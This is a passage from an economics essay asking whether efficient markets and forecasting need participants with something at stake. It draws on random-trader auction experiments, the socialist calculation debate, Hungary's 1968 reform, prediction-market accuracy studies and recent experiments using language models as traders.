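| First trade | Probability | What happens next | Total gain |
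|---|---|---|---|
| 100 buyer and 20 seller | 91% | The other two can never agree | 80 |
| 40 buyer and 20 seller | 5% | The 100 buyer buys from the 80 seller | 40 |
| 100 buyer and 80 seller | 4% | The 40 buyer buys from the 20 seller | 40 |

Average efficiency is about 96 percent. If buyers and sellers were instead paired at random, and each pair traded whenever both could gain, the total gain would be 80 half the time and 40 the other half, for an average efficiency of 75 percent. The auction does better because a random bid between 0 and 40 exceeds one between 0 and 100 only one time in five. No trader compares the two buyers' values, but each buyer's value limits its bids, and the auction puts the highest bid first.

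Without the no-loss rule, and with enough time, the programs would eventually sell both units. The total gain would then be the sum of the values minus the sum of the costs, 140 − 100 = 40, whoever traded with whom. This market would do no sorting, and its efficiency would be 50 percent. But if the second buyer's value were 70 instead of 40, the same indiscriminate trading would yield 70 out of a possible 80, or 88 percent. A market can therefore score well without sorting if the experimenter happens to choose favorable values and costs. This may explain much of the 90 percent efficiency that the unconstrained programs achieved in 1993.

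### The rules that produce the efficiency

*What Makes Markets Allocationally Efficient?* (Gode and Sunder, 1997) traced the result to particular rules of the auction. Markets lose gains from trade when traders accept losses, when they miss profitable trades, or when someone who should have stayed out takes the place of someone who should have traded. The no-loss rule prevents the losses, and repeated bidding reduces the number of missed trades. With the four traders above, any one round produces a trade about four times in ten. In the 2022 paper, Sunder puts expected efficiency at 50 percent if the auction stops after one round and at 81 percent or more if it continues.

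Two rules prevent most of the displacement: traders have to honour their offers, and better offers go first. Sunder reports that together they guarantee an expected efficiency of at least 75 percent when buyers bid for a unit, and a short calculation shows why. Suppose a unit costs nothing to supply. One buyer has a value of 100, and a very large crowd of other buyers have a value of *v*, which is less than 100. With so many random bids, the best bid from the crowd will be almost exactly *v*. The 100 buyer therefore loses the unit whenever his own random bid is below *v*, which has a probability of *v*/100. Each time this happens, the market loses 100 − *v*. The expected loss is

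*v*(100 − *v*)/100,

which is largest when *v* is 50, and is then 25. If the crowd hardly wants the unit, it rarely wins. If the crowd wants it nearly as much as he does, little is lost when it wins. Without these rules, the unit would go to a random member of the crowd, and if *v* were close to zero, nearly all the gain would disappear.

Letting sellers post asks as well raises the minimum to 81 percent, because an unsuitable buyer then has to outbid the right buyer and also meet the seller's ask. Collecting all offers before matching them helps too, although prices then take longer to emerge. If the seller accepts the first bid, displacement is as likely as in a lottery.

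### Swapping the cards

These rules apply to whatever values the traders are given. Suppose the good in the four-trader market is barrels of water during a drought. The buyer with a value of 100 runs a hospital ward, and the buyer with a value of 40 wants to wash his van. Then the experimenter mixes up their cards, so that the van owner's program has the 100 and the hospital's has the 40.

The programs bid as before, and 91 percent of the time the van owner gets the cheap barrel and the hospital gets nothing. Efficiency is still 96 percent when measured by the numbers on the cards, but 27 percent when measured by what the two buyers want. The auction would have ranked arbitrary numbers just as well.

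The experimenters in 1993 chose the values and costs and used the same numbers to score the result, so the standard of what mattered came from them. Their experiment shows that simple rules can find the best use of a good according to given values, even if no trader tries to find it, but it cannot show where sensible values would come from.

### Who applies the no-loss rule

Gode and Sunder called the no-loss rule a budget constraint and treated it as discipline that the market imposes on traders. If they are right, almost all of the difference between the two kinds of random program comes from the market. Gjerstad and Shachat argue in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency* that the traders are the source of this difference.

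A market can reasonably stop people from bidding more money than they have, but not from bidding more than the good is worth to them, because that value is private to each buyer. At the fish auction, the auctioneer can ask the restaurant owner to show that she has 500 euros, but only she knows that hake is worth nine euros a kilo to her, so only she can stop at nine. Gjerstad and Shachat note that a market could enforce the no-loss rule only by interrogating buyers, searching them and confiscating their surplus cash, and that a buyer could still lie about her value.

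Gjerstad and Shachat conclude that the rule is "individual rationality", meaning only that a trader never agrees to a trade that makes it worse off. The programs that followed it did well and the others did not, so the traders' behaviour does matter. Gjerstad and Shachat add that the economists Leonid Hurwicz, Roy Radner and Stanley Reiter proved a more general result in 1975. Under weak conditions, if people make random proposals that would not harm themselves, and their trades have no side effects on others, they will reach an outcome in which nobody can gain without someone else losing.

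Sunder still holds that efficiency is mainly a result of the rules. He describes the no-loss condition as so weak that it is almost indistinguishable from the limits markets place on spending. But he also says he assumes that traders can refuse an offer and have the judgement to avoid losses. He concludes that a "weak pursuit of self-interest may be sufficient", which is a weaker claim than saying motivation makes no difference.

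Gjerstad and Shachat have the stronger argument, since a market cannot hold traders to their values without information about what those values are. But their point supports the view that participants must care about something less than it may seem to, because individual rationality in their sense only requires a trader to have a limit and respect it. The hotel's buyer at the fish auction has such a limit, and so would software that bid in his place, even though it would have nothing at stake.

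Tubaro, responding to an earlier version of Gjerstad and Shachat's paper, takes a position between the two sides. She agrees that the no-loss rule describes the traders, but she objects that Gjerstad and Shachat's mathematics brings back the assumption that people get as much as they can. The random programs only avoid getting less than they already have. She calls this "more-than-zero" intelligence.

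Tubaro also points to a second assumption, which attracted less attention. Traders with several units had to trade them in order, starting with the one that offered the largest possible gain. She takes an example from the nineteenth-century engineer Jules Dupuit. A household might value its first two hectolitres of water, for personal use, at 50 francs each, the water for its garden at 10 francs, and the water for its fountain at 1 franc. Buying the fountain's water first and then going thirsty would be strange, so the ordering assumes some good sense. The importance of this assumption is less clear. Gode and Sunder obtained similar results when each trader had just one unit, which left nothing to put in order. Paul Brewer and colleagues (2002) kept replacing the traded units, so that supply and demand stayed the same, and found that random traders no longer moved towards equilibrium.

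Gode, Spear and Sunder (2004), in *Convergence of Double Auctions to Pareto Optimal Allocations in the Edgeworth Box*, extended the experiment to two-good economies whose traders have the same kind of preferences as A and B in the earlier example. The programs proposed exchange rates chosen at random from those that would make them better off. In all four economies, they kept trading until practically no mutual gains remained. They usually ended near the competitive outcome but not at it, so the goods were divided somewhat differently between the two groups. The rules and the no-loss condition can therefore produce an efficient outcome without determining who gets how much.

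In one trial, 28 people traded coloured chips, using tables that showed them what each combination was worth. According to those tables, 26 ended up better off. One of the other two ended up worse off, which could not have happened to a program with a no-loss rule.

### Whether prices settle down

Gjerstad and Shachat also dispute the claim that prices converge. The median standard deviation of prices within a trading period was 8.53 with random traders and 1.70 with human traders. It was 1.74 with a simple program that used past offers to estimate how likely a price was to be accepted and chose its own price accordingly.

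The disagreement is partly about what counts as convergence. In a market of random traders, buyers with high values and sellers with low costs tend to trade early and leave, so the range of possible prices shrinks and the last trade of the day is often near equilibrium. The next day, everyone comes back and prices scatter again. Gjerstad and Shachat imagine a wheat market where the first buyer pays 624 dollars, the next 371 and the next 736. They ask whether anyone would say the price had converged, and it seems fair to answer no.

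Erratic prices matter more for Hayek's argument than for the efficiency score. Random traders can allocate the goods on sale almost perfectly at such prices, because the auction needs only a bid that meets an ask. But someone who uses yesterday's price to decide what to do tomorrow, as Hayek's sardine canner did with tin, needs a price that reflects more than chance. In Gjerstad and Shachat's comparison, a modest ability to learn was enough to produce such prices.

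### Language models as traders

*Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) extends the 1993 result to present-day software. It argues that if good rules can make markets of nearly random traders efficient, rules will matter even more when the traders are programs with opaque objectives. Recent experiments with large language models support the view that rules matter, but they also show that capable traders can do badly in settings where random traders did well.

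*Artificial Institutions* (Chupilkin, 2026) had language models from four model families trade as four buyers and four sellers, with the same values and costs under five sets of market rules. The traders achieved 88.6 percent of the possible gains in a call market, which collects all offers before matching them, 71.5 percent in a continuous double auction, about 66 percent when one side posted fixed prices, and 56.4 percent when random pairs made each other a single offer. Only the rules changed, so they evidently had a large effect.

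The results also depended on which model traded. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash achieved 100 percent in the call market and 35.2 percent in the double auction, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better in the double auction, with 81.4 percent against 63.8. Each model had only one turn per period in Chupilkin's double auction, which removed the repeated bidding that Sunder considers important. The software also lowered any bid that exceeded the buyer's value, so the experimenter enforced the no-loss rule.

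In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) repeated Smith's experiment with 11 buyers and 11 sellers, using OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the smaller GPT-5.4 mini and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The prompt gave each model its value or cost and told it to maximise its profit and not to trade at a loss, but the market did not enforce the rule against losses. Average efficiency in the five rounds ranged from 36 to 67 percent for GPT-5.4, from 58 to 83 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and from 79 to 91 percent for GPT-5.4 mini. Prices stayed more scattered than among Smith's human traders.

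GPT-5.4 did worst because its traders held out for a better price. They improved their offers one cent at a time, and the round often ended before a buyer and a seller agreed on a price. Equilibrium would have produced six trades, but GPT-5.4 averaged between 2.2 and 3.8. A random bidder isn't trying to protect a profit, so it soon makes an offer that somebody can accept. Struski and colleagues acknowledge that longer rounds might have produced more trades. Their figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier 99 percent, because they included no random bidders and their market differed from the 1993 one in size and timing. Still, their experiment gives a plausible reason why an instruction to pursue profit could make a market less efficient.

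In 2025 Kushal Agrawal and colleagues treated high prices combined with tiny price cuts as a sign that language models were colluding in double auctions. Struski and colleagues reply that prices above the competitive level do not show collusion if the models also fail to reach that level when they act independently.

*Large Language Models as Strategic Bidding Agents in P2P Energy Trading Markets* (Lotfi, Ghrayeb and Abu-Rub, 2026) compares language models with random bidders in a simulated auction where households trade electricity. Households traded more electricity in the early rounds with the language models than with the random bidders. That favours the models if every trade is worth making, but volume alone does not establish efficiency, since selling both units in the four-trader market yields only half the gain from selling one.

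### What the numbers on the cards contain

The random programs in Gode and Sunder's market had no wish to make a profit, no memory and no ability to learn, yet the market was as efficient as one with human traders. The programs still had values and costs, however. Without the no-loss rule, their bids no longer depended on those values, so the bids no longer showed which buyers valued the good. The experiment is therefore good evidence that traders can do without aims and concerns of their own, provided that someone assigns them values and they bid within the limits those values set.

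A value also represents work that someone did before the trading started. Tubaro points out that what people will pay for one good depends on their income and on the prices of others. A failed coffee harvest, for example, makes tea worth more to many people. A random trader draws its bids from a fixed range and cannot work out that the range should change. Tubaro says that programs that could do this would need a more complex model of choice.

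Before the sardine canner can bid for tin, he has to work out what it is worth to him, which requires solving the frame problem in its wide sense. In Gode and Sunder's market, the experimenter would give him that value. The experimenter would also have decided that tin was the only thing for sale, so the canner could never find out that his customers would buy sardines in glass.

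## Managers instructed to imitate a market

More than fifty years before Gode and Sunder let random programs trade, the Polish economist Oskar Lange proposed running a whole economy through people who would follow assigned rules and have nothing at stake in the result. *On the Economic Theory of Socialism*, published in two parts in 1936 and 1937, was his reply to Mises's claim that a socialist state could not work out what anything cost.

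### Lange's rules

In Lange's scheme, the state owns the mines and factories. People still choose their jobs and spend their wages as they like, so consumer goods and labour have real markets. Machines, ore and tinplate do not. Instead, the Central Planning Board announces a price for each of them, and the managers of state enterprises have to take that price as given. The managers follow two rules:

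1. Use the combination of inputs that costs least at the announced prices.
2. Produce up to the point where one more unit would cost as much to make as it sells for. (Economists call the cost of one more unit the marginal cost, so the rule is that marginal cost should equal price.)

The board raises the price of whatever runs short and lowers the price of whatever piles up.

Suppose the manager of a state cannery packs sardines, which sell for 20 crowns a case. Each case needs either two sheets of tinplate or glass jars costing 11 crowns. His other costs rise with output and are *q*/10 crowns for case number *q*. For example, they are 10 crowns for the 100th case and 12 for the 120th. The board first prices tinplate at 3 crowns a sheet. Tin for a case then costs 6 crowns, less than glass, so under the first rule he uses tin. Under the second, he increases output until 6 + *q*/10 = 20, which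 gives 140 cases, and he orders 280 sheets. At the tinplate mill, sheet number *n* costs *n*/60 crowns to make, so the manager there produces only 180. The board sees a shortage of 100 sheets and raises the price to 5 crowns.

| Price of a sheet | Cases planned | Sheets ordered | Sheets made | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 140 | 280 | 180 | 100 too few |
| 5 | 100 | 200 | 300 | 100 too many |
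| 4 | 120 | 240 | 240 | Balance |

Neither manager has to want a profit, and the board does not have to know anything about packing fish. Two short programs could replace the managers. Shoppers mostly set the standard of what matters through what they will pay, here 20 crowns for a case, though the board decides how much the country invests. Lange correctly noticed, though he disliked the idea, that the rules would work just as well if the officials replaced the shoppers' preferences with their own, and would serve the van owner as readily as the hospital.

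The board found the right price for tinplate on its third attempt. With thousands of goods, though, correcting one price disturbs other markets. The theorems Kirman reviews give no more assurance that officials will find the right prices by trial and error than that traders will.

### Mises on playing at markets

Mises had already argued in *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920) that state enterprises, such as a coal syndicate supplying an iron syndicate, cannot form prices by charging one another unless each owns its means of production. He accepted that the branches of a large firm keep separate accounts, but said they can do so only because markets outside the firm have already priced labour and materials. Lange replied that the only prices a manager needs are the terms on which he can give up one thing for another, and that a board can announce those terms. The sardine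 example supports Lange, but nothing in it changes except the board's price, and Mises had granted that an unchanging economy could do without calculation.

Mises's better argument concerns change, and it depends on what people risk. In *Socialism*, the decisions that count are whether to build a new cannery, close an old one, or put the money into something else, rather than the cannery manager's daily decisions. Under capitalism, people make these investment decisions with their own money, and those who judge badly lose it to people who judge better. The manager only adapts to prices that such decisions have shaped. In *Human Action* (1949; fourth edition, 1996), Mises complains that Lange and others want people to "play market as children play war", and objects that "one cannot play speculation and investment".

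He also considers a way round this, in which the state acts as a bank and lends to whoever offers the most interest. Suppose it has 100 million crowns to lend. One manager has a project that is certain to return 108 million, so he can offer up to 8 percent. Another has a project that is equally likely to return 140 million or 40 million, an average of 90 million, and he offers 20 percent. If the project succeeds, he repays 120 million and keeps 20 million. If it fails, he hands over the 40 million and has nothing else the bank could take. The bank lends to him because he offers more, and gets back 80 million on average. If he had to cover any shortfall himself, he would stand to gain 20 million or lose 80 million, so he would not bid.

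This manager needs a stake because he wants to look successful and someone else would otherwise bear the loss. A program that reported its actual estimate of 90 million would not need one. But under capitalism, losses also take capital away from people who estimate badly, even if they are honest. A state could imitate this by cutting the budgets of managers whose forecasts fail. Mises objected to handing over such decisions because whoever decides where capital goes would then face the problem the director could not solve. Actual capitalism does not quite fit his picture either, since limited liability caps shareholders' losses and fund managers invest other people's savings.

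### Costs that nobody knows yet

In *Socialist Calculation*, Hayek (1940) declared two stages of the debate over, since economists had given up the ideas of planning in physical units such as energy and of having planners calculate all values themselves. Lange's proposal began a third stage, and Hayek's main objection was that Lange treated costs as known.

The cannery manager in the example knew that glass cost 11 crowns and that case number *q* cost *q*/10 to pack. In a real cannery, somebody has to find these things out, and also whether a different layout of the benches would save an hour a day. Hayek argued that people have to discover the cheapest method, and rediscover it whenever conditions change, and that the discoverer is often not the person running the existing plant. Under competition, an outsider who thinks he knows a cheaper way can set up at his own risk and undercut the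 others. In Lange's scheme he would have to persuade an official. A manager who uses the cheapest method he knows obeys both rules, even if a stranger could do the job for half the cost.

Inspectors could not easily catch this. Jacek Kochanowicz, who introduced the 1990 edition of Mises's paper, summarises Hayek as saying that it would take an army of controllers to check each manager's sums and compare them with the calculated costs of other methods. Hayek also doubted that a board could price goods made to order, such as ships. It can see a shortage of tinplate, but there is no stock of a particular ship to run low.

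Mises and Hayek have somewhat different requirements. Hayek needs people who are free to try a method without permission, and some test of whether it worked. An outsider who experiments on a grant because he enjoys it would satisfy Hayek, although the hope of profit explains why so many outsiders try new methods. He would not satisfy Mises, because he would be spending someone else's money.

### Hungary after 1968

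Nobody has run a country by Lange's rules. Hungary came closest, with a reform it announced in 1966 because, according to the economists Sipos and Tardos, obsolete and bureaucratic management was holding back development. In 1968 the government abolished compulsory output targets for state firms and told their managers to earn profits instead. *Managing Communist Enterprises* records that in 1969 Rezső Nyers, a secretary of the party's Central Committee, complained that some firms still had an unjustified monopoly, which made their managers lazy and left customers at their mercy.

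The Hungarian economist János Kornai explained the disappointing results by what he called the soft budget constraint. A firm has a hard constraint if it must live on what it earns or shut down. The constraint is soft if the firm can count on the state to cover its losses through subsidies, tax relief, easy credit or favourable prices. According to *The Hungarian Reform Process* (Kornai, 1986), the Hungarian state took so much from profitable firms and gave so much to failing ones that a firm's earnings had little to do with what it could keep. Managers therefore had good reason to spend time on ministries as well as customers.

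In the sardine example, suppose the cannery manager expects the ministry to refund any rise in the cost of tinplate. He keeps ordering 280 sheets whatever price the board announces. At a price of 4, which used to balance supply and demand, the mill now makes 40 sheets too few. The board has to raise the price to about 4.67 before the mill makes enough, and the cannery still saves no tinplate. If the mill were already at full capacity, no price increase would end the shortage.

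Hungary's reform is a poor test of Lange's rules. Managers were told to make profits, not to set marginal cost equal to price. Officials controlled many prices and did not simply move them to match supply and demand, and many firms had no domestic rival. The reform is a fairer test of Lange's assumption that everyone would follow the rules, which Kornai thought naive. Kornai compared Lange's planners to Plato's philosophers, who want nothing for themselves. Mises had made the same comparison in 1920 about the directors of a proposed socialist bank. Kornai also pointed out that managers want their firms to survive and grow, regardless of the rules.

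Hungary's managers had concerns of their own, and the arrangement failed to connect those concerns with serving customers. That is a strong reason not to entrust Lange's scheme to people, but little evidence against using participants that have no concerns. A program that applied the two rules would not lobby a ministry for a refund unless someone had given it a reason to.

### Employees who work for someone else's goals

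Mises knew that his opponents would cite company managers, who already work for other people's benefit, and he answered by pointing to the shareholders behind them. The economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon took the objection much further in "Organizations and Markets" (1991). He imagined a visitor from Mars whose telescope shows firms as green areas and market transactions as red lines. The visitor would see large green areas joined by red lines, rather than a red web with a few green dots, because so much of what people do for one another happens inside organisations.

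Most people who produce anything are therefore employees. On the usual assumption of self-interest, they have no reason to maximise the owners' profits beyond what the owners can monitor and reward, yet many large firms work well. Simon thought that pay and supervision explain only part of this. Orders don't cover most of what a job involves, and air traffic controllers in labour disputes can severely slow an airport by following their rules to the letter. He attributed much of the rest to identification, meaning that people take pride in their organisations and come to judge their own choices by the organisations' goals. He saw this in government agencies and charities as well as companies, and concluded that private ownership matters less to good performance than many economists suppose.

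This is a good reply to Mises's remarks about managers. It is weaker against his argument about capital, because Simon's firms operate among other firms. They buy at prices that outsiders helped to set, and a firm whose products nobody wants usually has to close, even if its staff are loyal.

Simon's account does not fit Lange's managers, who need only two rules. A foreman who stays late to save a batch of sardines has no financial stake in it, but on Simon's account he has come to care about it. The firm gave him something to care about, but he already had the capacity to care. Simon's evidence therefore shows that people can adopt goals that others assign, but not that a firm could be built from parts with no concerns. To show that, one would also need to know whether loyalty makes the foreman want the batch to succeed or only makes him attend to the purpose of his orders. If the second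 is enough, a machine that understood the purpose of an order could replace him without wanting anything. In people the two usually occur together, so we cannot learn from successful firms which one their success depends on.

### Computers and machine learning

Lange came to think that technology had settled the argument in his favour. In an essay published in 1967, he said he would now put the equations on a computer and have the answer in less than a second. But the problem Hayek raised was getting the knowledge to the centre, and recent work on machine learning bears on that more directly.

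Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig argue in "AI's Use of Knowledge in Society" (2025) that AI weakens Hayek's case in two ways, both of which favour more centralised decisions. It can turn know-how that only individual workers had into something others can record and own, and it lets a central office process far more information. A cannery that records every adjustment its workers make to a sealing machine, for example, could pass on much of what Hayek thought only the person on the spot could know. But their argument is mainly about how large and centralised firms will become, and such firms would still buy and sell in markets.

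Boettke (2023) addresses the stronger claim that computing power has made socialism feasible, which some writers call "technosocialism". He regards it as a repeat of Lange's proposal because it treats economic calculation as computing with data that competition must first discover. This is close to Hayek's point about costs. A model trained on the records of every cannery in the country may learn the cheapest method that anyone has tried, but the records do not contain untried methods. Mises had similarly asked what use the prices of 1900 would be to a planning director in 1949.

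A planner's machine could run trials instead of relying only on old records. For example, it could pack a thousand cases of a product in a new kind of film and track whether shoppers buy it again. It could also run many programs that pursue different guesses, which would partly address Hayek's concern that the people in charge of existing plants rarely find the best method. The trials would cost money, and most would fail. Someone would have to decide how many failures to pay for, and Mises thought that only people spending their own money could be trusted with that decision.

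## Prediction markets with money, with points and with nothing at stake

Mises's belief that people judge better with their own money is hard to test on investments, because nobody learns what a rejected project would have earned. It is easier to test on forecasts, which turn out right or wrong. In a prediction market, people trade contracts whose value depends on a future event. Some markets use real money and others use points, sometimes for the same events, so researchers can compare them with each other and with forecasters who have no money at risk.

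### How a price becomes a forecast

Suppose a contract pays 1 euro if Friday's ferry stays in port and nothing if it sails. A harbour pilot has seen a heavy swell offshore and thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the ferry will stay in port. The ferry's engineer knows about its new stabilisers and puts the chance at 40 percent. Each has 100 euros to bet.

Both can also buy the opposite contract, which pays 1 euro if the ferry sails. One of each always pays 1 euro, so the exchange sells the pair for that price. Suppose the two traders spend fixed shares of their money, like A and B in the exchange economy, and each trader's shares match his or her own probabilities. The pilot then spends 80 euros on "stays in port" and the engineer spends 40. Their 200 euros pay for 200 pairs, so the price of "stays in port" is 120/200, or 60 cents. In effect, the pilot buys 83 contracts from the engineer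 for 50 euros.

In general, if the traders have wealth W₁ and W₂ and believe in probabilities p₁ and p₂, the price is

(W₁p₁ + W₂p₂) / (W₁ + W₂),

which is the average of their beliefs, weighted by money. A restaurant owner who knows nothing about swells or stabilisers can look at the price and stock up in case Friday's delivery does not arrive. But 60 percent is not necessarily what someone who knew both facts would conclude, since the stabilisers might make this particular swell harmless.

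The weights change after each outcome. If the ferry stays in port, the pilot ends up with 133 euros and the engineer with 67. If they hold the same beliefs the following week, the price will be 67 cents. Money moves to whoever forecast better, as Mises thought it did among investors in capital markets.

Wolfers and Zitzewitz explain in *Prediction Markets* (2004) that the form of a contract determines whether its price reveals a probability, a mean or a median. For example, if a contract pays in proportion to a candidate's share of the vote, its price gives the share that traders expect on average.

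### Why rational traders might refuse to trade

The pilot in this example never asks why the engineer is willing to sell. Milgrom and Stokey's *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge* (1982) works out what happens when every trader asks this. Their example has two traders and five possible states of the world, which we can picture as kinds of weather. Both traders know the probabilities in the table, but neither can always tell which weather it is.

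| Weather | Ferry stays in port | Ferry sails | The pilot sees | The engineer sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% | 1 or 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 5% | 15% | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 |
| 3 | 5% | 5% | 3 or 4 | 2 or 3 |
| 4 | 15% | 5% | 3 or 4 | 4 or 5 |
| 5 | 5% | 20% | 5 | 4 or 5 |

Suppose the weather is 3. The pilot knows only that it is 3 or 4, so she thinks the chance that the ferry stays in port is 20 out of 30, or two thirds. The engineer knows only that it is 2 or 3, so he thinks the chance that it sails is also two thirds. A bet of one euro at even odds looks good to both of them.

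But the engineer would recognise weather 1 and refuse to bet, because the ferry would probably stay in port. So if the pilot sees "1 or 2" and the engineer accepts, the weather must be 2, and she will probably lose. She should refuse whenever she sees "1 or 2". The engineer should likewise refuse whenever he sees "4 or 5", because the pilot would refuse in weather 5. If the pilot sees "3 or 4", she can work out that the engineer would accept only if the weather is 3. Her chances of winning and losing are then equal, so the bet is worth nothing to her. If she dislikes risk even slightly, she will refuse, and so will he.

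Milgrom and Stokey proved that this holds whatever the rules of the market, on four assumptions:

1. The traders dislike risk.
2. Before the new information arrived, they had already made every trade that could benefit them all.
3. When a trade happens, it is common knowledge that everyone finds it acceptable, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.
4. They agree on how to interpret evidence.

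The last assumption is weaker than the shared prior that summaries of the theorem often mention. The pilot and the engineer may disagree about how often the ferry stays in port, as long as they agree on how likely a given swell is on days when it stays and on days when it sails. They would already have made any worthwhile bet on how often it stays.

The theorem implies that when the market reopens, prices can change even though nobody trades, and the change makes each trader's private information redundant. Milgrom and Stokey asked how information gets into prices if the people who have it don't trade, and left the answer to models of how prices form. Uneasy Money's *More on Arrow's Explanatory Gap and the Milgrom-Stokey Argument* (2021) objects that they avoided the question by assuming that every trader can calculate the equilibrium price.

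People may trade if one of the theorem's assumptions fails. A hotel owner who loses guests when the ferry stays in port might pay 70 cents for a contract she thinks is worth 60, because it insures her against that loss. Her concern comes from outside the market, and the theorem does not cover her because she has not yet bought her insurance. Other people trade because they interpret the same evidence differently or enjoy betting. Marginal Revolution's *Five open questions about prediction markets* (2006) raises the problem of attracting uninformed traders to a game that is zero-sum at best, and expresses doubt that most people will find it more fun than Las Vegas. A sponsor can also subsidise trading by running a program that always offers to buy and sell.

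None of this shows that a market needs participants who care about something. Gode and Sunder's random programs would trade in these conditions, because they infer nothing from other traders' offers. Programs that buy whenever the price is below their own estimate would also trade, and would produce the 60-cent price. Trade stops only when the traders reason carefully and can gain nothing but one another's money.

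### Who pays to find things out

The pilot learned about the swell through her work, much as the people near Hayek's tin mine learned that it had closed. Other information costs money. In *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980), Grossman and Stiglitz asked who would pay for it.

In Grossman and Stiglitz's "On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets", traders can hold a safe asset or a risky one. For a fee, a trader can learn part of what determines the risky asset's return, while the rest is unknowable. Traders who do not pay see only the price. If the price revealed everything the fee buys, traders would stop paying, because they could learn the same thing from the price for free. But if nobody paid, the price would reveal nothing and someone would gain by paying, so neither situation can last.

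A stable outcome requires noise, such as random changes in the supply of the asset, which outsiders cannot tell apart from the effects of information. Traders then pay for information until paying and not paying are equally attractive. In the case that Grossman and Stiglitz solved in full, the proportion of the purchased information that the price fails to reveal is

(e^(2ac) − 1) / n,

where *a* measures the traders' dislike of risk, *c* is the fee, and *n* is the ratio of the variation that the information explains to the variation that nobody can predict. If *ac* is 0.05 and *n* is 1, the price hides about 11 percent of the information. If the fee doubles, it hides about 22 percent. The amount of noise does not appear in the formula, because extra noise makes the price harder to read and leads more traders to pay, and the two effects cancel exactly.

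The result gives one good reason for a stake. Traders who buy information have to recover the cost from people who trade for other reasons. If a sponsor pays a program to gather the information, the program does not need to profit from it, but the sponsor has to decide what is worth finding out.

### Real money against play money

In *Prediction Markets* (2004), Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers and colleagues compared two exchanges over 14 weeks of the 2003 American football season. Traders on TradeSports used their own money, and trades averaged $7,530 per contract. NewsFutures gave its players free play money, and about 100 of them traded on each game. For 208 games, the researchers recorded the last price before noon on game day. They also entered both sets of prices in an online contest in which 1,947 people estimated each team's chance of winning.

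The contest awarded 100 − 400*l*² points per game, where *l* is the probability the forecaster gave to the losing team. Someone who always answered 50 percent would score zero. The logarithmic score in the table is the logarithm of the probability given to the winner, and scores closer to zero are better.

| Forecast | Average probability given to the loser | Average contest score | Average logarithmic score |
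|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50 percent | 0.500 | 0 | −0.693 |
| Average of the contestants | 0.443 | 9.3 | −0.649 |
| Real-money market | 0.439 | 12.4 | −0.631 |
| Play-money market | 0.436 | 12.4 | −0.631 |

After 14 weeks, the play-money market ranked 11th in the contest, the real-money market 12th, and the average of the contestants' forecasts 39th. The three-point gap between the play-money market and that average was enough to distinguish them with 99 percent confidence, so a similar advantage for real money over play money would probably have shown up.

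The lead author ran NewsFutures, so he had a stake in the result, though the scores are easy to check. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues suggest that two effects cancelled out. Real money gives people more reason to look for information, but it also gives rich traders more influence, however they got their money. If the ferry engineer had inherited 800 euros and bet them the same way, the price would have fallen from 60 cents to 44, although nobody had learned anything about the ferry. On a play-money exchange, players can become rich only by forecasting well.

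Later comparisons disagree. E. S. Rosenbloom and William Notz found that real-money markets were significantly better at predicting whether the Dow Jones index would rise or fall each day, and at predicting a small set of other outcomes, including some in politics and tennis. They found no significant difference for North American team sports. *Incentive and Accuracy Issues in Movie Prediction Markets*, by Gruca, Berg and Cipriano, summarises these results and reports two explanations from Rosenbloom and Notz. First, in team sports everyone can see what to expect from bookmakers' odds, whereas on other questions informed people may seek out real-money markets. Second, losers in a real-money market eventually run out of cash and leave.

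Gruca and colleagues then tested films instead of team sports. For 19 films released between 1998 and 2007, they compared box office forecasts from the Iowa Electronic Market, which uses real money, and the Hollywood Stock Exchange, which uses play money. They measured each error as a fraction of the average of the forecast and the actual figure. The mean error was 0.41 with real money and 0.31 with play money, a difference just short of statistical significance. But the stakes in Iowa were small. In about half of the Iowa markets, all the traders were students trading with 5 or 10 dollars from the organisers.

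The film *Tears of the Sun* shows the limits of a financial incentive. On the night before it opened, the Iowa market price implied an 87 percent chance that it would take more than 60 million dollars in four weeks. It took 41 million. The contract that eventually paid a dollar cost about 3 cents that night, so traders could have multiplied their money thirtyfold by buying it, but apparently too few of the people allowed to trade knew enough to do so.

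The play-money exchange did not become more accurate between 1999 and 2002, although one would expect it to if good forecasters had steadily gained influence. Gruca and colleagues suspect that the many newcomers diluted good forecasters' influence. *An Empirical Investigation of the Forecast Accuracy of Play-Money Prediction Markets* (Slamka, Luckner and colleagues, 2008) found that play money was about as accurate for the 2006 football World Cup as two professional bookmakers, who stood to lose heavily if they set the wrong odds.

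These results are evidence against the view that people forecast well only if they can lose their own money, at least on subjects that the public follows closely. They don't show that people can forecast well without caring about anything. NewsFutures let its richest players bid for prizes worth a few hundred dollars, and Slamka and colleagues' traders could win prizes in a lottery. Players also wanted to rank high, and many of them probably cared about football long before they heard of either exchange.

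### Markets and polls

The Iowa market became famous for beating opinion polls. *Suckers are Born but Markets are Made* (Oliven and Rietz, 1995) reports that its vote-share prices on the eve of the 1992 American presidential election missed the candidates' actual shares by 0.2 percentage points on average. The final polls missed by between 1.2 points (Harris) and 3.8 points (Gallup). This was one election, and Oliven and Rietz chose the market partly because it had been so accurate. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the polls, which record how people say they will vote, because traders can read every poll and consider what it missed.

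Many of these traders made simple mistakes. Suppose a pair of contracts, one on George Bush and one on Bill Clinton, costs a dollar, and someone is offering 54 cents for the Clinton contract. A trader can buy the pair and sell the Clinton contract, which leaves the Bush contract for 46 cents, so paying 48 for it is a mistake. Traders who accepted other people's offers made such mistakes 37.7 percent of the time, compared with 5.39 percent for those who set the prices. Oliven and Rietz conclude that a well-informed, experienced minority kept the prices accurate. Tetlock compared contracts on financial and sporting events and found that prices were no better calibrated where trading was easier.

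*Prediction Without Markets* criticizes researchers for mostly ranking forecasting methods and paying less attention to how much better one is than another. In the football study, averaging the contestants' answers gave the losing team a probability of 0.443, and the real-money market gave it 0.439. A forecaster who already has that average would gain little by setting up a market on the same games.

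### Pooled forecasts from language models

Someone can pool forecasts from language models without a market or money by putting the same question to several models, getting a probability from each, and combining the probabilities with a formula. The only consequence for a model that answers badly is that someone may give it less weight next time.

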